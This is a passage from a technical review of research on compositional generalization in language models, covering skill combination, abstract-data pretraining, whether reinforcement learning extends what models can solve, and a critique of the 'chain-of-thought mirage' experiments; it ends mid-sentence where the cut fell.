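Other pairs of skills mostly followed the pattern. As coverage rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy on size rose from 46.3% to 99.7% for unseen combinations of position and size, and accuracy on number rose from 38.2% to 97.4% for unseen combinations of color and number. The number of images grew along with coverage in these experiments, so the effects of the two are harder to separate. For combinations of shape and number, however, the models got the shape right in only 10.0% of cases even at 75% coverage, mostly because they drew objects that touched and merged.

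Covering more combinations teaches a model to recombine values it has seen. It is a different matter when the test asks for a value outside the training range:

| Skill | Values in training | Accuracy on unseen values inside the range | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | a central square 36 pixels wide | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
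| Number of objects | 2 to 7 | not tested | 52.5% |

For size, every model still succeeded at a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. Skills could also interfere with each other. In models that controlled both position and size, asking for a position outside the range reduced accuracy on size to 8.9%, although the requested sizes were all within range.

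Results varied widely between runs, which the averages in the last column do not show. Of ten models trained on rotation with different random seeds, four had average errors of 2° or less outside the range, while three had average errors above 30°. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported either success or failure. Results also depended on the model's design. The default models received the requested size through a simple linear layer. With a more elaborate encoding that is common in transformers, accuracy outside the range fell from 51.5% to 7.1%, so the poor results there are not due to the data alone.

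Users can ask language models for more combinations of skills than anyone could list. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, mapped skills by how often they occur together in real instructions. They chose combinations that linked different but related areas of the map and had a language model write 4,000 training examples using them. On WildBench, a test of complex instructions, Llama-3-8B scored 23.0 after this training and 19.7 after training on the same number of examples with randomly paired skills.

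The advantage over random pairing held for all six models tested. But for two models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the new examples hardly changed the WildBench score (from 45.4 to 45.7 and from 28.6 to 29.0), while the randomly paired ones lowered it. WildBench also uses another language model to judge the general quality of answers, and doesn't test specific combinations that were missing from training. The result is therefore better evidence that incoherent combinations do harm than that well-chosen ones teach models to combine skills.

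### Abstract data before ordinary text

Some training content has no language in it. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models briefly on sequences produced by simple algorithms, then on the material of interest. The sequences included balanced brackets, sorted lists, lists with their duplicates removed, and the output of Rule 110, a system in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbors.

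In very small transformers, training first on different sequences improved different abilities. Bracket sequences raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a retrieval task that required finding the value for a given key among 30 pairs. Sequences generated by Rule 110, a cellular automaton, helped most with adding numbers written backwards, raising accuracy from 76.4% to 91.0%. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit, so it came from their structure and not just from the symbols or the extra training.

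Jiang and colleagues then tried to combine the benefits. They took the attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates. They took the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, from a model trained on Rule 110. After putting them together, they trained the new model on each task as before:

| Starting point | Retrieval | Addition | Backwards addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
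| No abstract data | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Attention layers from duplicate removal | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Feed-forward layers from Rule 110 | 8.7% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 77.1% |
| Both | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |
| Whole model from Rule 110 | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |

They describe the effects as additive, but the table doesn't strictly support this. On backwards addition, each set of layers alone lowered accuracy, by 22.0 and 5.9 points. If the effects were additive, the combined model would have scored 48.5%. It scored 82.9%, better than the model with no abstract data. A search that tested one component at a time would have rejected both. The combined model had the best average over the four tasks, but on backwards addition it was still worse than the whole model trained on Rule 110.

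Several mixtures of two kinds of abstract sequence led to better prediction of ordinary text or computer code than the same total number of tokens of either kind alone.

The benefits also carried over to larger training runs. When Jiang and colleagues started with about 2 million abstract tokens, a model needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same prediction error. It needed 67% as much text for documented code and 86% for mathematics, where they used somewhat more abstract tokens. More abstract data wasn't always better. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and their training runs were short by commercial standards.

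*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses much more varied training data. Each sequence shows a 12 by 12 grid of cells changing over time. Each cell has one of ten states, and a small neural network with random parameters determines its next state from its neighborhood. Every sequence uses a new random network, so a model can't memorize the rules and has to work out each one from the earlier grids. This resembles the many-task conditions in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, but with patterns instead of equations.

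The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids before training them on ordinary text. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, had up to 6% lower perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) than the same model trained without the grids. Training first on the grids also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, almost ten times as much material.

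Gains in actual abilities were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Programming showed no significant improvement.

The best grids depended on the data the model trained on afterwards. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the data. Training on web text benefited most from grids that were hard to compress, while training on code benefited most from simpler ones. Web text is itself harder to compress than code, so they suggest matching the complexity of the abstract data to that of the target data. This hypothesis is useful but rests on only a few corpora.

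They also looked for attention components that find earlier occurrences of a pattern, which researchers think are important for in-context learning. Models trained on the grids had 22 times as many of these components as models with random parameters, so training on the grids can produce them. This doesn't show that the components explain the later gains, because training on ordinary text produces them too.

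The two studies disagree about which layers store the useful part of the early training. For ordinary language, Jiang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the feed-forward layers than by keeping only the attention layers. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers did the most damage, and that keeping the feed-forward layers could hurt. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of abstract data, in which case a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

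### Skills that fail when put together

If models could learn skills separately and then combine them freely, researchers wouldn't need to search for combinations. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested a strict version of this idea. Each skill was a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors placed in front of the input. The researchers left the model's own parameters unchanged and combined two skills by placing one block after the other.

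Six of the skills changed strings of digits. One moved the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighboring digits, turning that result into 66747328. The researchers tested 27 ordered pairs of these skills on four language models. On three models, they also tested up to 30 pairs of skills for editing names and totals in short records.

Nearly all the skills worked well alone but almost always failed when combined. When a model had to apply both skills in one call, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%, depending on the model and task. When it applied the first skill, wrote down the result and then applied the second in a separate call, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Every pair compared did significantly worse in one call than its separate skills would predict. Using two calls also gives the model more computation and a written intermediate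 result, so the difference isn't due only to interference between the blocks.

The researchers then tested several explanations:

- Poorly learned skills were not the main cause, since the gap remained when they considered only skills that worked well alone.
- Position was part of the problem. Moving a digit skill 20 positions away from its input, with nothing in between, was enough to disable it in 63 of 66 cases.
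- Training the skills with random material inserted made them much more robust to such changes, but it didn't fix the combinations. On one model, a second learned skill still disabled the first in 73 of 81 cases.
- The length and strength of the second block didn't fully explain this. On two of the four models, most skills survived a random block of the same length and strength but not a learned one. On the other two, the random block often did the damage as well.

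One experiment trained a skill alongside the block it would later work with, and median accuracy for such pairs rose to 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. When the researchers replaced that block with one that performed the same operation but came from a separate training run, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own. Training had mostly fitted the skill to one particular block rather than to the operation that the block performed.

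Why the blocks interfere is still unclear. The researchers copied internal states from successful runs into failing ones, and blocked or altered parts of the network. Some of these changes restored individual combinations, but the researchers found no single cause that applied across pairs. However, the digit skills usually combined well with operations that the model already knew and that had appeared beside them during training.

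Further training on eight examples of the combined task improved many pairs, but it often destroyed the retrained skill's ability to work alone. Practicing the original task at the same time prevented most of this damage. The improvements still didn't transfer well to new pairings. On one model, the researchers trained a skill to follow several others, using 256 examples for each pairing. The skill then reached 90.4% accuracy after those skills but 10.4% after one they had left out.

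The set had only six skills, so the retrained skill had been trained with at most four partners. In the drawing experiments by Sethi and colleagues, four partners gave mixed results and six were enough. The systems are too different to expect the same number, but a set with dozens of skills would show whether training with more partners eventually enables a block to work with a new one.

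## Testing whether reinforcement learning moves the boundary

When a model has learned two skills but can't combine them, developers can let it practice on combined problems and reward correct answers. Some researchers find that this reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, while others find that it teaches combinations the model couldn't manage before. Experiments with controlled data explain much of the disagreement.

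### How a reward changes the model

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, describe the standard algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

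advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, all eight answers will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

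### Evidence for amplification

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the models before reinforcement learning) caught up and then overtook them when given many attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

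Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate per attempt while lowering its average chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in 0.01%. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51% because it now almost never solves B.

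Lucky guesses could also explain the base models' late success, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the school word problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues also used pass@k to test distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model often solved problems that its base model didn't solve even with many attempts, so pass@k can detect a real expansion in a model's abilities. They conclude that, unlike distillation, current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the base model.

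In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues controlled what their models learned in pretraining. According to Qu, they varied the mixture of pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated a model's output on patterns the mixture had already established. Models pretrained on different mixtures behaved differently after the same reinforcement learning.

A model's test scores can rise after reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with a lot of mathematical training, as it practiced on 100 mathematics problems. Its test scores rose. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the training must have strengthened habits it already had. The same treatment cut OLMo 3's score on school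 word problems from 86% to about 32%. Anyone who claims that a model learned something from its rewards should therefore compare it with a model that got random ones.

### Strategies that the data has to supply

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which problem-solving strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning. Their problems used the numbers 0 to 10, written as random labels instead of digits, and results wrapped around after 10. In half of the problems, the model had to apply a series of steps to a given number. In the other half, it had to find the starting number from the result.

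Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, carrying an unknown x if necessary and solving for it at the end. Backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes the steps one at a time. Each is easy for one kind of problem and awkward for the other.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on solutions to problems with 2 to 5 steps. One version learned only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third learned both, with the strategy chosen at random for each problem. All three got about 80% right. The researchers then trained each version with reinforcement learning on problems with 6 to 9 steps. On these harder problems, the forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model trained on both strategies learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95% in each of its three runs.

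The single-strategy models never found the other strategy, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies. This is clearer evidence than a comparison of commercial models could give, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data lacked. But the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which discourages new strategies.

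Broader reasoning habits seem to matter in the same way. According to Qu's summary, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) identified four useful ones: checking one's work, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. Models without these habits gained less from the same reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on text rich in these habits let a model that had stopped improving continue to improve.

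### Evidence for new combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could add a specific skill to a model. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B first solved problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did.

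In the second stage, the model practiced on some of the functions without seeing their definitions again. The test combined the remaining functions, so the combinations were new and the model had not practiced on the functions in them during the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
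| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Practice on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to 15%. It even helped with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown operations but had practiced combining only string functions reached 35% accuracy on three-operation puzzles.

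So reinforcement learning did more than make the model repeat its solutions to the training problems. Whether it taught a new skill depends on what counts as new. Yuan and colleagues count a strategy as new if it combines known skills to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. A skeptic could reply that Llama had almost certainly been trained on computer code with nested functions and already solved about 5% of the three-function problems, so practice only made a familiar procedure reliable with unfamiliar functions. Even so, calling the gain "amplification" would greatly understate its size and generality.

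The first row of the table also accounts for an earlier negative result. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise recommends training on combined tasks, and finds that doing so also improves the individual skills.

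New combinations can differ in structure as well as length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree. In a balanced tree such as (a + b) × (c − d), two separate calculations feed into a final one. In a lopsided tree such as a − (b × (c + d)), each calculation after the first uses the result of the previous one. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers and with tree shapes absent from their training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and stayed unreliable on trees that lean to the right. Because this gap appeared even between trees with the same number of levels, a test that varied only problem length would have missed it.

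### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. Their small model had learned in pretraining to solve word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then gave copies of it the same amount of reinforcement learning, each on problems with 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20 operations.

On problems within the pretraining range, every version improved its pass@1 but none improved its pass@128. Beyond that range, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, with the most consistent gains from practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The base model failed most of those problems but solved some in 128 attempts. Practice on problems that were already easy or far too hard didn't produce the same gains.

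The zero gain within the range is hard to interpret because the base model's pass@128 there was already close to 100%, so the score had almost no room to rise, whatever the model learned.

On this account, Yue and colleagues found amplification because ordinary mathematics and programming tests resemble a lot of pretraining text, and Yuan and colleagues found new combinations because their functions appeared in none of it. This explanation is hard to confirm for the models Yue and colleagues tested, since nobody outside the companies knows what text those models were pretrained on.

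For developers, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing practice problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing again as it improves.

Reinforcement learning also needs some earlier exposure to the subject matter. In the experiment with story settings, exposure in 1% of the pretraining data was enough, but 0.1% was not. Where reinforcement learning worked, pass@128 rose by up to 60%. For short problems, the successful models mostly reused solution structures from another setting that had appeared in pretraining with problems of every length. For problems with more than 10 operations, they produced more structures of their own.

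In this setup, the threshold lies between about 10 million and 100 million tokens. The pretraining corpus stayed the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the threshold depends on the number of these tokens or their share of the corpus. If it depends on their share, a developer with a corpus a thousand times larger would need a thousand times as many.

### Dividing the budget with mid-training

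Zhang and colleagues then asked whether some of the computation for reinforcement learning would be better spent on mid-training. To compare the two, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

equivalent tokens ≈ 5/3 × problems × answers per problem × tokens per answer

In reinforcement learning, the model generates 6 answers of up to 2,048 tokens each for every practice problem. This takes as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only mid-training provided worked solutions. The model had to find them itself in reinforcement learning.

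For problems with 11 to 14 operations, the model did best on a single attempt with 80% of the budget in mid-training, but for problems with 15 to 20, it did best with 80% in reinforcement learning. On these hardest problems, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Worked solutions apparently let the model succeed often enough to learn from practice, which then improved it further.

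### Full-solution support

Qu turned this idea into a measurement called full-solution support, which is how often a model produces a complete correct solution across many samples before further training. This differs from knowing the primitives, since a model may perform every operation correctly but never combine them.

The definition of the boundary has to include a number of attempts. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in a strict sense the base model can already produce every solution, and reinforcement learning can only make it more likely. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. For training, the useful question is whether the model produces a correct solution within the number of attempts that developers can practically run.

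Qu tested the idea with the two operations on five-digit strings introduced above, rotating the string and adding 3 to its first digit. Some versions of each model learned only rotation, and others learned both operations. Some also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Then every version went through the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning, with a reward only if every step was right. The table gives the success rate on one attempt before and after, with the second figure averaged over three runs:

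| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
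| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Except for Gemma in the fourth row, versions with no successes before reinforcement learning gained nothing, while versions with a few successes gained a lot. Mastering both operations did not guarantee improvement, since two of the three models that had done so stayed at zero.

Reinforcement learning extended what some of these models could do in a fixed number of attempts. With both operations and 300 combined examples, Qwen2.5 solved 53% of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning and 97% after it. Qwen3 already solved 89% beforehand, and most of its improvement was in reliability.

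Qu concedes the experiment doesn't show that testing the primitives improves predictions once full-solution support is known. But the primitives clearly make that support easier to create. With the same 300 examples, Qwen3 reached 0.3% when it had learned only rotation and 75.1% when it had learned both operations.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, the model stayed below 3%. Most of the improvement came from first fine-tuning it on combined examples, which brought it to about 40%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many tokens in total.

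### Why Gemma improved from zero

The likely explanation for Gemma, as noted earlier, is that it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning, so few that its most likely test score was zero.

If each of the six had one success in its 64 attempts, the success rate was

6 ÷ (2,000 × 64) = 6 ÷ 128,000 ≈ 4.7 per 100,000 attempts

The test consisted of 150 × 64 = 9,600 attempts. At that rate, Gemma should have had 0.45 successes on average, and the chance of none at all was

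(1 − 0.000047)⁹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 64%

The six successes are unlikely to have been lucky guesses, because Qu's program required every intermediate string to be right.

The calculation assumes that the training and test problems were equally hard and that the attempts were independent. If some of the six problems had several successes, the rate per attempt would be higher, but the successes would also be clustered. Counting problems instead of attempts avoids this difficulty and gives the same answer, since 0.997¹⁵⁰ is also about 64%. But because the estimate is based on only six problems, the chance of a zero on the test could be from about 38% to 85%.

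Qu found the six successes only after seeing the surprising result, and does not report a count for the two Qwen models that stayed at zero. If the explanation is right, those models' logs should contain fewer successes or none.

Gemma's scores afterwards are also odd. It solved 47.6% of problems in one attempt and only 50.0% in 64 attempts. Either it solved about half of the problems nearly every time and the rest almost never, or the three runs ended with very different results, which the average doesn't show.

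### Setting the starting probability directly

Qu changed full-solution support by adding examples, but the examples may also have taught the model other things. Clay and colleagues chose a task with almost nothing else to learn. The model had to produce one particular movie quotation, and they measured how often it did so before and after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2-7B from 3.5% to 99.9%, Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B only from 0.3% to 0.7%. After the researchers raised Qwen2-1.5B to 8% by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning took it to 92.5%. When they trained Qwen2-7B to avoid the quotation, its rate fell to zero and stayed there. Since the same model succeeded or failed depending on its starting probability, that probability was very likely the cause.

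These rewards were all-or-nothing. Clay and colleagues argue that the limit disappears if the reward also counts partial progress. When they rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the quotation letter by letter, it reached nearly 50%.

Another experiment used the same method on a single problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B initially solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while training that gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%.

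A model with a 3.9% success rate has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so the striking improvement doesn't show that a model can learn something it almost never does. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer, its success rate started at zero and partial credit didn't raise it, although the model did learn to reach more of the intermediate results. The reward also contained much of the solution, because someone had to know which five intermediate results to look for.

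Partial credit helps less when it covers many problems. When Zhang and colleagues based 80% of the reward on the share of correct steps and 20% on the final answer, pass@1 rose by 4 to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

### Right answers that teach nothing

A model can answer a problem correctly during training and still hardly improve on it. Chen and colleagues followed individual mathematics problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. Qwen2.5-0.5B never produced a correct answer to about 24% of these problems during training, and it improved steadily on another 26%. On 30%, it produced correct answers but hardly improved. Two larger models also had many problems of this last kind.

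To test whether the model failed to improve on some problems because correct answers were too rare, the researchers saved correct answers and reused them so that every group of eight had exactly one. The model still didn't improve on those problems. Removing the usual limits on large changes to the model didn't help either, nor did adding similar problems or splitting the hard ones into parts.

Part of the explanation seems to be bad reasoning. When Chen and colleagues had another AI model grade the solutions that reached correct answers, solutions to the stubborn problems scored much lower, even before training. In one example, the model made several errors about the volume of a solid but still arrived at the right number. Rewarding such an answer reinforces the errors. Counting correct final answers therefore overstates full-solution support, and some of the stubborn problems may have had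 none.

Chen and colleagues also compared the changes that different problems would make to the model's parameters. The changes from problems the model struggled to learn had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on the others didn't carry over. Models with extensive mid-training showed more overlap on hard problems, but the researchers didn't test whether those models later learned them.

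### Why easy problems help with hard ones

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) shows with a proof how, in an idealized case, rewards can be frequent and still useless. Its task has two chains of n points. The model sees all the links, in any order, and a starting point. It names one point after another until it reaches the end of a chain, and it earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point.

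At first the model wanders, with a slight preference for moving forward. Sometimes it makes a long jump, and after that it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the chance of such a jump and S is the chance of finishing correctly without one, then

chance of a reward = (1 − h) × S + h × ½

When the starting point is near the end, the model often finishes before it jumps. Moving forward then makes a reward more likely, so the model learns to move forward. From a distant starting point, the model almost certainly jumps at some point. It still earns a reward about half the time, but that reward is almost unrelated to whether its steps were good.

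Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if a share c of the training examples starts within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, in a time at most proportional to n²/(cε²). It can then handle any starting distance. They also proved that if every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

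The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer and an idealized form of training. It also depends on the model's initial preference for moving forward, so here too reinforcement learning strengthens something already present. The model ends up with a method that works on chains far longer than it could follow at the start.

Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on systems of equations with difficulty levels from 1 to 15 and tested it on level 15. The model scored 52.9% after practicing only on level 15, 96.2% after practicing on all the levels, and 91.6% after practicing on levels 1 to 10, which are all easier than the test. Practicing only on very easy problems didn't work. The paper also treats the 52.9% as a failure, which is harsher than the score warrants.

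Training problems are useful when good steps noticeably raise the chance of a reward. This refines the advice to practice at the edge of a model's ability, because a model may need problems easier than its current limit to learn which steps are good.

### Agents that search for information

An agent can act several times before it answers, for example by searching a collection of documents. Extra attempts can't always make up for too few searches in each one. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to look up the director's name before it can look up the person. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts with up to T rounds of searching in each.

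Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 200 questions in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on expert solutions. The base model and the two trained versions each had 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, with up to five searches per attempt. The base model solved 77 questions. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. After fine-tuning it solved 73, gaining three and losing seven.

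On a single attempt, the agent trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%). It did better only when given more than about four attempts, and its advantage kept growing up to 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with the base model overtaking the trained model as the number of attempts grew.

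The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training had no effect, a split as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. The control test also supports this caution. On 100 mathematics problems without any searching, where the training should have made no difference, the agent gained three problems and lost three.

The comparison between the two kinds of training provides stronger evidence. Nine questions were solved only by the agent trained with reinforcement learning and one only by the fine-tuned agent. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning also made the agent's searches much more uniform. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned agent used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

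Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift in probability toward strategies that the base model already had. This explanation is close to what Yue and colleagues mean by amplification, and it implies that the base model would solve the five extra questions if it had more attempts. Giving it a few thousand more attempts at only those five questions would test this with little compute.

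## When a failed experiment shows a real limit

One success proves that a recipe can produce an ability, but one failure counts only against the conditions of that experiment. To conclude that a whole kind of model can't do the task, researchers would also have to rule out success with:

- different data, such as more examples, more varied combinations or a small dose of direct evidence
- more parameters, more layers or another architecture
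- longer training, another order of examples or reinforcement learning
- a different test, with examples in the prompt, written steps or more attempts

Nobody can test all of these conditions, but a failure can still be good evidence if a capable model would very probably have succeeded. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that a kind of model can or can't learn a task. If a kind that can learn it would pass their experiment 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that it can from 50% to about 9%:

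(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model can learn a skill from its training data. If a model that can learn the skill would pass the experiment only 20% of the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 44%. Repeating the experiment helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because they may all share the same fault.

### The "brittle mirage" experiment

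*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University, draws a very broad conclusion from failures. It calls chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer, a "brittle mirage" when test questions differ from the training data. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July 2026.

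Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on the letter puzzles introduced at the start. One operation shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. A typical puzzle gives four letters and names two operations. The model writes the result of the first operation, then the remaining operation, then the answer. The main model had four layers and 32 hidden dimensions (the numbers that represent each token inside the network), with about 68,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-2 Small.

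The researchers then tested the models on puzzles that differed from the training data in various ways:

| Change between training and test | Fully correct solutions |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| New combination of two familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% |
| New letters, or familiar letters in a new order | 0% |
| 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters instead of 4 | 0% |

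Models trained on only one number of steps also failed on other numbers of steps. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question lowered accuracy, especially when the change affected the letters or the operations. But deleting a letter or an operation also changes the problem, so this doesn't test format alone.

The errors are more informative than the scores. One model, trained only on puzzles that shifted and then rotated, had to shift HUSP twice, which gives HUSP again. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first shift, but then named rotation as the remaining operation and answered HFCU. When the puzzle called for rotating first and shifting second, the same training always produced the right answer but the wrong intermediate string. The model had shifted first, and the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

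### A shortcut in the training data

The failure on new combinations has a simpler explanation than a general inability to reason. In one version, the training data contained shift–shift, shift–rotate and rotate–shift, and the test was rotate–rotate. Every training puzzle that began with a rotation therefore ended with a shift. A model that ignored the second instruction in those puzzles and always shifted would make no mistakes in training but fail almost every test puzzle.

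It would still be right when shifting and rotating give the same string, as they do for ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which is enough to account for the reported 0.01%.

The training data covered three of the four possible combinations, but when the rotation came first, only one operation ever followed it. Having too few pairings also limited the drawing models of Sethi and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test with a third operation, which reverses the string, and scores reached only 7% and 9%. But they again used two operations at a time, so the data contained the same shortcut.

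The failures with other lengths and letters have similar causes. If every training string has four letters, always writing four letters works for all of them. When the researchers arranged the training text to expose the model to varied lengths, it did better on strings of other lengths. The training data also doesn't specify what the shift does to letters that never appeared in a question.

The ability was also easy to restore. When about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data showed the missing operations, the models quickly learned to handle them. The researchers describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the training range. That's a fair warning to developers, but the small share of examples needed also suggests that the models lacked very little. New letter strings were harder for the models, and fine-tuning on strings that differed from the test strings in three places hardly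 helped.

### Larger models with the same data

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiments with two model designs and sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, which scored 8.5% on new combinations, and Qwen3-14B, which scored 0.01%. After training on two-step puzzles, neither model solved any one-step puzzles, and the better of the two scored 0.26% on three-step puzzles.

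These checks make it unlikely that the main model failed only because it was tiny. They don't test whether the training data caused the failure, because the larger models trained on the same kind of puzzles. Fine-tuning used about 3 million examples in one rigid format (24,000 steps of 128 examples), which may have suppressed more flexible habits that the models already had. A useful control would be to test the models before any fine-tuning, with both operations explained in the prompt.

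A better test of the general claim would use perhaps twenty operations and leave some pairs out of training, so that no operation predicts the next one. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions came close to this. Their model solved most of the new pairs, but it had also gone through ordinary pretraining.

The paper supports its view with a theorem:

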